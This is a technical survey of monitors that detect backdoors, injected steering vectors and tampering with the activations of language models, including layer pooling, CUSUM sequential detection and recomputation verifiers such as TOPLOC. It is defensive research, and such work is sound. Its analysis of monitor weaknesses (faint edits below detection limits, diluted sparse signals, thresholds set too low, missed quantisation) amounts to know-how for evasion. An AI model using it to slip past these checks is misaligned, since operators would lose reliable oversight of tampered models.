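Akinwande and colleagues scanned a speech recogniser's activations to detect recordings altered to produce a false transcript. The AUROC was 0.973 on one set of recordings and 0.982 on another, but only at the best of four layers. At another layer it was 0.038, so the altered recordings nearly always scored as more normal than the clean ones. This may be because the scan looked only for unusually high activations, and the alterations lowered them. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't compare results across layers to choose the best one.

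Rateike and colleagues therefore looked for deviations in both directions. They gave two language models 800 statements about cities, 10% of them false, and scanned for the false ones. In BERT, an early model with 768 nodes per layer, only about 10% of the flagged statements were false, which is no better than chance. In OPT-6.7B, which has 4,096 nodes per layer, a scan of layer 20 found about 60% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements it flagged were false, which implies a false positive rate of about 8%. A classifier trained on labelled false statements about other topics found 74%, but with a false positive rate of about 17%.

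This was a limited test of higher criticism, because the scan covered only cutoffs between 0.05 and 0.5 and left out the far tail, where higher criticism has its main advantage. Detecting false statements also differs from detecting tampering, since nobody had altered the activations.

Later that year, *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) changed the method to store a histogram of each node's clean values instead of the values themselves. This cut memory use by about 30% and made calculating p-values up to four times faster, with similar detection performance. Nobody seems to have published a test of subset scanning on a language model with tampered activations.

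### One score per layer

Min and colleagues' monitor, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (April 2026), has had a much more relevant test. It reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model produces any output, and works as follows:

1. **Take differences.** Subtract each layer's vector from the next layer's. This leaves what each layer added.
2. **Score each layer.** For every coordinate of the difference, subtract the clean mean and divide by the clean standard deviation. The layer's score is the length of the resulting vector.
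3. **Put the layers on one scale.** Subtract each layer's average clean score and divide by the standard deviation of its clean scores.
4. **Pool the layers.** Calculate the Mahalanobis distance of the whole set of layer scores from the clean average, using a covariance matrix stabilised by Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
5. **Set the threshold.** Score each of 200 clean examples with a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199, and set the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it.

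If a prompt's score is above the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message instead of the model's answer. The monitor slows the model by less than 0.1%.

The design works with 200 examples because it ignores correlations between coordinates. It estimates only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, plus the correlations between the layer scores. Min and colleagues tried 16 candidate signals on Llama-3 and found that the differences between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones.

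The layer score doesn't use the direction of a change, so it is insensitive to small changes. With 4,096 independent standardised coordinates, the faint edit of length 6.4 would raise the score by less than half a standard deviation, while a change of length 20 would raise it by more than four.

### Results on 56 backdoors

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on 56 backdoored models, one for each combination of four base models, two hidden behaviours (negative sentiment and refusing to answer) and seven kinds of attack. The triggers ranged from a single word to a writing style. Without the monitor, nearly all the backdoors worked almost every time.

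The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor. It also shows a simpler monitor that reads only the third-from-last layer:

| Model | Layers | Passed, all layers | False positives, all layers | Passed, one layer | False positives, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
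| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.7% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6.8% | 15.6% | 8.2% | 10.7% |

One backdoored model accounts for much of the Llama average, and another for most of the Qwen2.5-14B average. About 77% of triggered prompts got past the monitor in each. Min and colleagues exclude both models from their headline averages because the models behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts, which left little difference to detect. Without them, the averages fall to 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. Ordinary testing would probably catch such a model even though the monitor did not.

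The detection rates are impressive for a monitor that has never seen an attack. Labelled examples improved detection only moderately. On Llama, Min and colleagues trained classifiers on the same layer scores using triggered prompts from other attacks, and the best classifier missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for the monitor.

The false positives are a more serious problem, because the monitor would refuse about one ordinary request in seven. CleanGen, a rival defence that compares the model's tokens with those of a clean reference model, made only 1.6% to 3.6% of ordinary answers incoherent. Compared with the monitor, it let through fewer attacks on Llama (1.3%) but more on Qwen2.5-7B (3.7%) and Gemma (12.3%).

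Min and colleagues attribute false positive rates above their 10% target to chance variation in a sample of 200. But the rate was above 10% for 53 of the 56 models, which suggests a systematic cause, unless the models all shared an unlucky set of clean examples. The threshold step may be the cause. As described, it leaves each example out when estimating the covariance between layers, but not when calculating the means and standard deviations used for the layer scores. The calibration examples would then look slightly more normal than new clean prompts, and the threshold would be too low.

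### When pooling dilutes the signal

Pooling all the layers protects against choosing the wrong one. The most informative layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer monitor missed 70% of triggered prompts for one backdoor and 48% for another, while the pooled monitor missed at most 1.5% for either backdoor.

But pooling can also hide a strong signal. In one backdoored version of Qwen2.5-14B, layer 45 alone separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.989, but the pooled monitor missed 10% of the triggered prompts. The single-layer monitor, which happens to read layer 45 in this model, missed only 2%, at about the same false positive rate.

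The arithmetic from earlier sections explains why. If layer scores are normal, triggered prompts shift the scores of a layer with an AUROC of 0.989 by about 3.2 standard deviations. At a 15% false positive rate, a monitor that reads only that layer should miss about 1.4% of triggered prompts, close to the 2% observed.

Suppose the monitor adds up the squared scores of 48 independent layers, and only one layer has shifted. On clean prompts, the total averages 48, with a standard deviation of 9.8. The shift adds about 10.5, only slightly more than one standard deviation, so the monitor misses about half of the triggered prompts. The real monitor did better, presumably because other layers also carried some of the signal.

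The Mahalanobis distance, like the chi-square test, is better suited to dense signals than to sparse ones, such as one shifted score among 48. In the same calculation, a test based on the largest layer score would miss only about a quarter. A monitor could run this test alongside the Mahalanobis distance, with a stricter threshold for each, to detect both sparse and dense signals.

Llama shows the same trade-off. For one backdoor, the pooled monitor missed 30% of triggered prompts and the single-layer monitor missed 0.5%. For another, the pooled monitor missed 5.5% and the single-layer monitor missed 41.5%.

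### An alarm doesn't prove tampering

These monitors detect unusual activations, which can have causes other than tampering. Min and colleagues also ran their monitor on models with no backdoor, and it flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used a well-known role-play jailbreak. Operators may welcome those alarms, but the monitor also flagged 27% of harmful requests that used no jailbreak on Llama and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. An operator investigating an alarm would have to find out whether the model had been altered or the user had just asked for something unusual.

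The same problem affects tests of backdoor detection. A trigger is often an odd piece of text, so a monitor might react to the text rather than the hidden behaviour. Running the triggered prompts through a model without the backdoor would show which one it reacts to. Some indirect evidence suggests that Min and colleagues' monitor detects the behaviour. Jailbreaks containing gibberish mostly disturbed the first few layers, whereas backdoors usually showed up in the middle or late layers.

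In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from Alice prompts alone, so they could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. To prevent this, Johnston and colleagues made a second version with 16 names of each kind, and tested the detectors on names they had not seen before. The detector used to compare the two versions did worse on the second in nearly every task, and often much worse.

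They also made the test questions harder than the clean ones, so a good detector had to respond to a change in how the model reached its answer but not to the change in difficulty.

### Quirky models

Results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, many detectors were nearly perfect. On other tasks, the average AUROC for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53. Some of those failures mean little, because Llama had not properly learned the quirk on three of the tasks. But it had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently when estimating populations and judging sentiment, and the averages were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

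Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC over all tasks of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Johnston and colleagues don't give false positive rates. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread for quirky and other answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 catches about half of the quirky answers at a false positive rate of 10%, and about 15% at a rate of 1%.

Combining layers often helped. One detector, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an example is with how isolated its neighbours are. On multiplication questions in Mistral, its average AUROC for a single layer was 0.85, and combining the layers raised this to 0.99. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, combining them raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.85.

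Pooling different detectors was less useful. Johnston and colleagues found that methods based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Another approach, which estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the answer, had a correlation of only 0.60 with these methods, but a simple combination of the two approaches did no better.

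Pooling across requests looked more promising. Some detectors also used the unlabelled test prompts as a batch, and could search for directions in which these varied more than the clean prompts did. The best of these averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral, against 0.85 for the best detector that scored each prompt alone. However, the batches contained many quirky prompts. The advantage may not hold when such prompts are rare, since subset scanning on images lost its advantage when altered cases were rare.

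The study also gives a rough idea of how large a change must be to be detected. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

For 4,096 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, those ratios correspond to changes of length 6.4 and 20. The first is the faint edit used as an example throughout this report, and the second is close to the 18 calculated earlier for a monitor that doesn't know the direction. Real coordinates are correlated and differ in scale, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests the theory gives the right order of magnitude.

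### Detecting an injected steering vector

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on models that process both images and text. The tampering is more direct than training a backdoor or quirk into a model, because altered model code adds a steering vector at one layer when a trigger is present.

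The monitor measures the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and the next layer's. In an untampered model, the activations of neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions, and an added vector disturbs this. An isolation forest, trained only on clean examples, then combines the similarities. It repeatedly splits the examples at random and flags those that end up alone after unusually few splits.

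On BLIP, an older image-and-text model, the monitor used 12 similarities and had a target false positive rate of 10%. It caught 1,386 of 1,500 steered prompts (92.4%), with a false positive rate of 9.93%. On Qwen3-VL, it used three kinds of similarity at each of 36 steps between layers, for a total of 108 measurements. It caught all 500 steered prompts and wrongly flagged 13 of 500 clean ones (2.6%). With so few false alarms, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 4.4%.

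Briglia and colleagues also traced each alarm back to the input. In Qwen3-VL, the most influential token was the trigger in 499 of 500 cases, and removing it cleared the alarm in 491. This gives an operator something more specific to investigate than an anomaly score alone. The monitor could have been detecting the trigger itself rather than the steering, but this is unlikely because the trigger was an everyday word.

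These results may not extend to small edits. Adding a vector at right angles to the activations reduces the cosine similarity by only 0.5% if the vector is a tenth as long as the activations, and by about 11% if it is half as long. The monitor was also calibrated for a change that enters at a single layer.

### Comparing the monitors

The monitors faced different attacks on different models, so the detection rates below are not a ranking:

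| Monitor | What it pools | How it pools | Detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset scanning, OPT-6.7B | Nodes and statements | Highest-scoring group | 60% of false statements | About 8% |
| Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting | Layers | Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage | 91–99% of triggered prompts | 12.5–15.6% |
| Quirky-model detectors | Coordinates, then layers | Mahalanobis distance | Average AUROC 0.74–0.82 | Not given |
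| Steering detector, BLIP | Layers | Isolation forest | 92.4% of steered prompts | 9.93% |
| Steering detector, Qwen3-VL | Layers | Isolation forest | 100% of steered prompts | 2.6% |

When tampering is rare, nearly every alarm would be false even at the lowest of these false positive rates. The monitors are therefore better suited to choosing which requests to check with a more reliable method.

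Most of these tests also used tampering strong enough to change the model's behaviour reliably. They show that pooling can detect a change of unknown form, but not how well it detects a weak one. No one has tested higher criticism here with enough clean examples to use the far tail.

AI companies run monitors that read activations, mainly to find out what a model is thinking rather than whether someone has altered it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of one model trained to describe an activation vector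 in words and another trained to reconstruct the vector from the description.

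## How quickly can a monitor notice tampering that begins partway through?

The monitors described so far score a whole prompt or request at once. If an edit starts 300 tokens into an answer, a score for the whole answer dilutes the tampered tokens with 300 clean ones, and it is available only when the answer is complete. A monitor that updates its evidence after every token could raise the alarm while the model is still writing.

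Tampering can begin within a response, for example when a condition in the text triggers an edit. The monitor then has only the rest of that response as evidence, perhaps a few hundred tokens. Tampering can also begin between requests, for example when an intruder takes over a server. The monitor can then pool evidence over thousands of requests, but these come from different users and cover different topics.

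### False alarms and delay

A monitor that tests every token has many chances to be wrong. Its false alarm rate over time is usually expressed as an average run length, the average number of clean tokens before a false alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains why this differs from a rate per response. If answers are about 120 tokens long, a monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of clean answers raises only about one per 10,000 tokens.

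The detection delay is the average number of tokens from the start of the tampering to the alarm. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Suppose a measurement x is normal with standard deviation 1, and tampering raises its mean from 0 to μ. For one reading, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (tampered over clean) is

μx − μ²/2.

If readings are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add up. For an edit that began at token k, the evidence is the sum from token k onwards. The monitor doesn't know k, so it uses the starting point that gives the largest sum. Whenever a running sum falls below zero, starting afresh gives a better result than carrying the negative total forward. The monitor can therefore keep a single number, S, and update it at each token:

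S becomes max(0, S + μx − μ²/2).

This is CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. On average, each token lowers the sum S by μ²/2 on clean text and raises it by the same amount on tampered text. The reset stops S from falling below zero, and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold.

Here is an example with μ = 1, a threshold of 4 and tampering that starts at token 6:

| Token | Reading | Reading − 0.5 | S |
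|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

The alarm sounds at token 10, the fifth tampered token, although no reading exceeds 2.33, the threshold for a single test with a 1% false positive rate. The last reset was at token 5, which correctly suggests that the tampering began at token 6.

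These readings were luckier than average. With a threshold of 4, the average delay is about 8 tokens, and a false alarm occurs about every 340 clean tokens. Stricter thresholds give the following results, from a standard approximation, with CUSUM tuned to each shift:

| Average run length | Clean 500-token responses with an alarm | Delay, shift of 1 | Delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 63% | 9 tokens | 26 tokens |
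| 5,000 | 10% | 14 | 44 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 18 | 62 |
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 23 | 80 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 5 tokens for a shift of 1, and about 18 for a shift of 0.5. This is because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the run length, and each tampered token adds an average of μ²/2 towards it, where μ is the shift.

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do much better. For long run lengths, the smallest possible delay is about log(run length)/D, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of a tampered token. For a normal shift, D is μ²/2. CUSUM reaches this limit as the run length grows. (The formula is only approximate at finite lengths. For a shift of 1 and a run length of 50,000, it gives 22 tokens, slightly more than CUSUM's actual 18.)

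### A change between requests

The same recursion works with one score per request. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) recommends monitoring deployed models this way, scoring each interaction and raising an alarm when the sequence of scores departs from its normal behaviour.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and accepts one false alarm a day. An intruder takes over the server, and each tampered request's score rises by half a standard deviation. If CUSUM is tuned to the share of requests affected, the average delays are:

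| Share of requests tampered with | Delay in requests | Delay in time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86 | 7 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 4,900 | 7 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 148,000 | 3.6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 740,000 | 18 hours |

In the last row, detection takes almost as long as waiting for the daily false alarm. The third row also depends on very accurate calibration, because tampering with 1 request in 100 raises the average score by only 0.005 standard deviations, and a change in what users ask about could easily raise it as much. Xie points out that prompts, users and reference documents all shift after deployment, so a monitor should look for changes in a score relative to its recent history.

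Outside auditors already look for changes of this kind in commercial services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months, requesting the probabilities of a single token every hour. It compared neighbouring windows of 24 samples and reported a change when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two of the providers said they could not share details, so it is unclear how many of the suspected changes were real. Because each window covers a day, the method also takes hours to react.

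*API-TAIL* (2026) tested a harder case, in which a provider secretly answers 10% of queries with a different model. With 200 queries, it detected the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the original model and the set of prompts. Both methods use only outputs to look for changes of model or software, and they would miss an edit that doesn't affect the auditor's queries.

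### Monitoring thousands of activations at once

A monitor can read many activations at every token of a response, such as Llama-3-8B's 131,072 residual stream values. Each value gives a stream of measurements, and an edit may affect only a few of these streams, so the monitor again needs a rule for combining them.

Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, combine CUSUM with higher criticism. At every time step, their procedure does the following:

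1. Update a CUSUM for each stream.
2. Convert each CUSUM to a p-value, based on how CUSUMs vary in clean streams.
3. Calculate higher criticism from all the p-values. In their experiments, the search covered the smallest 20%.
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, and list the streams with p-values up to the best cutoff as suspects.

The paper's formula for higher criticism has the observed share of p-values in its denominator. With 100 streams and a search over the smallest 20%, this version cannot exceed 5, but the threshold in the simulations was 9.93. The simulations presumably used the version with the expected share in the denominator.

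The theoretical delay follows from the detection boundary. After Δ tampered tokens, an affected stream contains as much evidence as a single measurement shifted by μ√Δ. The strength parameter r is proportional to the square of the shift, so it effectively becomes Δ × r. The change becomes detectable once this exceeds ρ\*(β), the boundary for a single test. Gong and colleagues proved that the delay therefore approaches

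ρ\*(β)/r, rounded up to a whole number,

and that no alarm rule based on these stream-by-stream p-values can be faster in the limit.

With 131,072 streams, r is μ² divided by 2 log(131,072), which is 23.6. For β = 0.6, about 111 streams are affected and ρ\* is 0.1. A shift of 0.5 gives r = 0.0106, so the delay is 0.1/0.0106 = 9.4, or 10 tokens after rounding up. Other cases work the same way:

| Shift in each affected stream | Delay, 111 affected | Delay, 3 affected |
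|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38 tokens | 177 tokens |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

The theorem assumes that the streams are independent and normally distributed, and that all affected streams change at the same moment and by the same amount. It also requires the monitoring period to be short compared with log N, where N is the number of streams. Here log N is about 12, so the theorem guarantees little for a response of several hundred tokens. The CUSUM version also requires a known shift size. The generalised likelihood ratio doesn't, but it has to compare many possible starting points at each token.

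Real delays would be longer even if the streams were independent. In a single test at a 5% false positive rate, HC+ needed a shift of about 2.3 to catch half of the edits that affected 111 values. Building up that much evidence takes about 21 tokens for a shift of 0.5 and 6 for a shift of 1. A 5% false positive rate is also very loose for a test that runs at every token.

Gong and colleagues' simulations show a similar gap. When 10 of 10,000 streams shifted by 1, the formula gives a delay of 5 steps, but the simulated delay averaged about 12, with one false alarm per 5,000 steps. The gap shrinks slowly as streams are added. Gong and colleagues also discarded the first 200 or so steps, when the distribution of the statistic was still settling. Many chatbot answers are not much longer than that, so a practical monitor would need thresholds that depend on the token's position.

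### Other ways to combine the streams

The simulations compared higher criticism with several rivals. This table shows average delays with 10,000 streams, a shift of 1 and one false alarm per 5,000 steps:

| Rule | 1 affected | 10 affected | 100 affected | 1,000 affected | All affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher criticism | 25.8 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Smallest p-value | 25.8 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
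| Fisher's method | No alarm | 998 | 263 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Xie–Siegmund | 64.5 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chan | 37.3 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first three rules use the same CUSUM p-values, so they differ only in how they combine them. Higher criticism is never worse than the smallest p-value, but for sparse changes its advantage is tiny. Fisher's method does very badly unless at least a tenth of the streams change. (Each simulation stopped after 1,000 steps, so an average of 998 means that it almost never raised an alarm.)

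The Xie–Siegmund rule assigns each stream a small prior chance of being affected, uses it to calculate a likelihood ratio for that stream, and adds the logarithms across streams. Streams with little evidence of a change therefore contribute little. Chan's rule is similar but is designed for changes that are only just detectable. Both beat higher criticism when 100 or more streams change. They may be at a disadvantage when few streams change, because they have to estimate the size of the shift, while Gong and colleagues' CUSUM assumes it is known.

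Another approach replaces higher criticism's cutoffs with a smooth score. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Likelihood Scores for Sparse Signal and Change-Point Detection* that a test that counts p-values below a cutoff treats one just below it the same as one far below it, which loses information about exactly when the change happened. Their score always gives a smaller p-value more weight. Huang (2023) adapted it to live monitoring in *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood*. In a test with 100 streams and a shift of 1, Huang's rule took about 26 steps to detect the change when one stream changed and 1 step when all of them did. A simpler rule that adds up the streams' CUSUMs took 53 steps and 3 steps.

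### Sequential monitors for language models

Researchers have built several monitors that accumulate evidence token by token. Most of them look for something other than activation tampering, and only one of these four reads activations:

| Monitor | What it reads | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Output probabilities | Prompts that plant faulty reasoning |
| Hallucination monitor | Text features and output probabilities | The start of a false statement |
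| Entropy monitor | Output probabilities | Adversarial text added to a prompt |
| TrajGuard | Activations at eight layers | Jailbreaks |

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for prompts that contain a trigger and lead the model through plausible but faulty reasoning. The attack leaves the model's weights unaltered. For each token of the answer, the monitor calculates how much the prompt raised the token's log probability. It then subtracts 2, because an ordinary prompt also makes its answer more probable, and adds the result to a running sum (CUSUM). For the sum to grow, the prompt has to make tokens more than about seven times as probable on average.

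STAR's AUROC was at least 0.989 on two 8-billion-parameter models across three attacks and five sets of questions. It was weaker in some tests of larger models. On a letter-manipulation task with Qwen3 32B, for instance, the AUROC for one attack was 0.75, and STAR caught 66% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. STAR runs after the answer is complete, so it uses CUSUM to pool evidence and not to stop the model early. It might also miss a steering vector, since an edit present both with and without the prompt could largely cancel out.

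Of the four studies, only Itkin's measures delay against a theoretical limit. It used 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination, and 33 features for each token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best monitor, a small recurrent network feeding a CUSUM, took 11.5 tokens, but it caught only 24% of hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the monitors tested averaged between 56 and 66 tokens.

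A CUSUM that assumed independent, normally distributed features took about 41 tokens to detect tampering, while a simple classifier without accumulation took 31. Like averaging, CUSUM magnifies errors in the assumed distribution. Most of the improvement over the simple classifier came from scoring each token better, which saved about 13 tokens, while accumulation saved 4.5.

Accumulation helped much more in Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. Their monitor measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, as the model reads a prompt, and uses the operator's fixed instructions as the baseline. They tested it on 1,012 adversarial prompts and 1,012 ordinary ones that were about equally predictable overall. On Llama-2-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for the single most unusual token to 0.88 with CUSUM.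 It ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 across six models. For about 80% of the prompts that raised an alarm on Llama-2-7B, the alarm came only inside the adversarial text, compared with at most 46% for methods that average over fixed windows.

The length of the change may explain the different results. Hallucinations in Itkin's data lasted about 11 tokens on average, which leaves little evidence to accumulate, while adversarial text can continue to the end of a prompt. Tampering that persists for the rest of a response should be more like adversarial text.

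Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not subtract anything from each standardised reading, so their sum has no downward drift on clean text. It would tend to grow roughly with the square root of the prompt's length, so a threshold set on short prompts could give many false alarms on long ones.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest match to an activation-tampering monitor. As a model writes, TrajGuard uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare the model's activations with those for harmless and harmful instructions. It averages the scores over eight tokens and eight layers, then smooths them over time, instead of using CUSUM. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and has a language model judge the text so far.

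TrajGuard intervened an average of 18 to 33 tokens into the answer on most of the 12 jailbreaks tested, and about 86 tokens in on the slowest type. In one model, the activation monitor alone wrongly stopped 18.4% of harmless requests, and adding the judge cut this to 1%. The judge can filter out these false alarms because a jailbreak produces harmful text. An activation edit might produce text that looks harmless, in which case a judge that reads only text couldn't tell a real alarm from a false one. TrajGuard also learned from 10,000 harmful instructions, while a tampering monitor may have no examples of the edit it needs to detect.

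### Successive tokens are not independent

The delay calculations above assume that each token provides independent evidence, but neighbouring tokens in real text share a topic, a style and often a sentence. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that activations are correlated across token positions, and that the correlation grows in deeper layers. Removing features that persist over a stretch of text significantly reduced the correlation, so these features account for much of it.

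If clean readings one token apart have a correlation of c, those two apart have c², and so on, then the variance of a long sum is (1 + c)/(1 − c) times what it would be for independent readings. This factor is 3 when c = 0.5 and 19 when c = 0.9. The number of tokens needed to collect the same amount of evidence grows by the same factor, so a delay of 10 tokens would become about 30 or 190.

False alarms also become more frequent if the threshold stays the same. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 would make them roughly ten times as common. A monitor should therefore set its threshold using complete clean responses, with their tokens in the original order.

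This correction can be too pessimistic when an alarm comes quickly. The scores of Itkin's best monitor had a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. The formula for independent scores predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, and correcting for the correlation raised that to about 126. The observed delay was 11.5 tokens, counting only the hallucinations the monitor caught.

A more basic problem is that legitimate text also changes partway through, for example from prose to computer code, and CUSUM is designed to detect lasting shifts like this. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a way to check whether the normal pattern is stable. It compares each token's activations with those from 5 to 20 tokens earlier, throughout a text. If the similarities change with position, one null distribution won't fit the whole response.

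Correlation between successive readings can help a monitor detect the moment tampering starts. If clean readings have a correlation of 0.9, the monitor can predict each reading from the one before and examine the errors, much as innovated higher criticism does. An edit that suddenly adds 1 to a stream then produces an error of 2.3 standard deviations at the first tampered token, which is about the shift HC+ needed in the 111-value example. Itkin cites a similar pattern in hallucinations, where an earlier study detected the first hallucinated token with an AUROC near 0.8 and later ones with an AUROC near 0.5.

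But the jump lasts only one token. After that, the previous reading is also shifted, so the monitor's predictions include most of the edit, and the average error falls to 0.23 standard deviations.

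## Can recomputing the same input expose tampering?

An operator with the original weights can calculate what the activations should have been. They run the same tokens through a trusted copy on another machine and subtract one set of activations from the other. The topic, language and length are the same in both runs, so their effects cancel in this paired comparison, leaving only the edit (if there is one) and small numerical differences between the machines. A monitor without a clean copy of the model has to learn from examples how much activations normally vary.

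### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model produced 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs of the same input, even though it always chose the most likely token.

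Software can fix the order of the additions so that machines of the same type give identical results. Any difference would then show that something had changed. But many services mix GPU types and software, so they need a statistical test that tolerates harmless differences.

Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, compared with 1 for the variation between texts. The faint edit of length 6.4 moves each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1, which is a tenth of the standard deviation between texts but ten times the standard deviation of these differences. For a monitor that doesn't know an edit's direction, a paired comparison reduces the edit length needed to catch 90% of cases at a 1% false positive rate from about 18.4 to 0.18.

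Real numerical noise is less uniform because rounding errors grow with the size of the number. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart just above 1, but 4,096 apart near 696,320, the largest activation that Chen and colleagues found in Gemma-3-27B. One rounding difference at that size would outweigh everything else in the vector, so a paired test still has to treat massive activations separately.

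### TOPLOC

The verifier needs a record of the original activations, but a vector of 4,096 numbers in bf16 takes 8,192 bytes per token. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in January 2025, stores about a thousandth of that:

1. **Record.** For every 32 tokens, the service notes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer.
2. **Compress.** It fits a polynomial that passes through these points and stores only the coefficients.
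3. **Compare.** The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the runs agree, the polynomial gives nearly the same values. At a position that the service didn't record, it gives an essentially arbitrary one.
4. **Decide.** A single threshold, tuned to work across all models, sets how much disagreement is acceptable.

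The verifier processes the finished answer all at once instead of generating it token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this processing at three to five times that of generation.

TOPLOC detects large changes well. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that TOPLOC was nearly perfect at detecting added instructions such as "Always praise tacos" and caught 97% of cases in which a provider skipped layers. But it caught only 73% of cases in which the provider replaced weights with a simpler approximation, and 62% of cases in which the provider stored them in 4 bits. Its overall detection accuracy in the paper's tests was 82.6%.

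One possible reason is that TOPLOC records the activations that are rounded most coarsely. Between 32 and 64, bf16 values are 0.25 apart, so a shift of 0.1 would leave the stored number unchanged more often than not.

### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' Activation-DiFR (November 2025) records a random mixture of all the coordinates instead:

1. **Record.** The service and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix, which has k rows. The rows are at right angles to each other and have length one. The service multiplies the activation vector by this matrix and stores the k results as a fingerprint.
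2. **Compare.** The verifier reruns the text, applies the same matrix, and measures the ordinary straight-line distance between the two fingerprints.
3. **Pool.** It averages the distances over a batch of tokens, after capping extreme values.
4. **Decide.** It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs, which can include several types of GPU.

A few numbers are enough because of a simple property of random directions. Write δ for the change that an edit makes to the D coordinates of the activation vector, and P for the matrix. Along any full set of D perpendicular directions, the squared components of δ add up to |δ|². If the directions are random, each expects an equal share, |δ|²/D. The k directions in the fingerprint therefore capture, on average,

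|Pδ|² = (k/D) × |δ|².

The projection shrinks the noise in the same proportion. If numerical noise is independent with standard deviation s in each coordinate, it also has standard deviation s in each stored number. The expected squared distance between fingerprints is then

- k × s² without tampering
- k × (s² + |δ|²/D) with tampering.

For the faint edit, |δ|²/D is 0.01 and s² is 0.0001. With k = 8, tampering raises the expected squared distance from 0.0008 to 0.0808. The increase is about a hundredfold for any k, but a small k is less reliable. About one 8-row matrix in 100 captures less than a fifth of the expected change.

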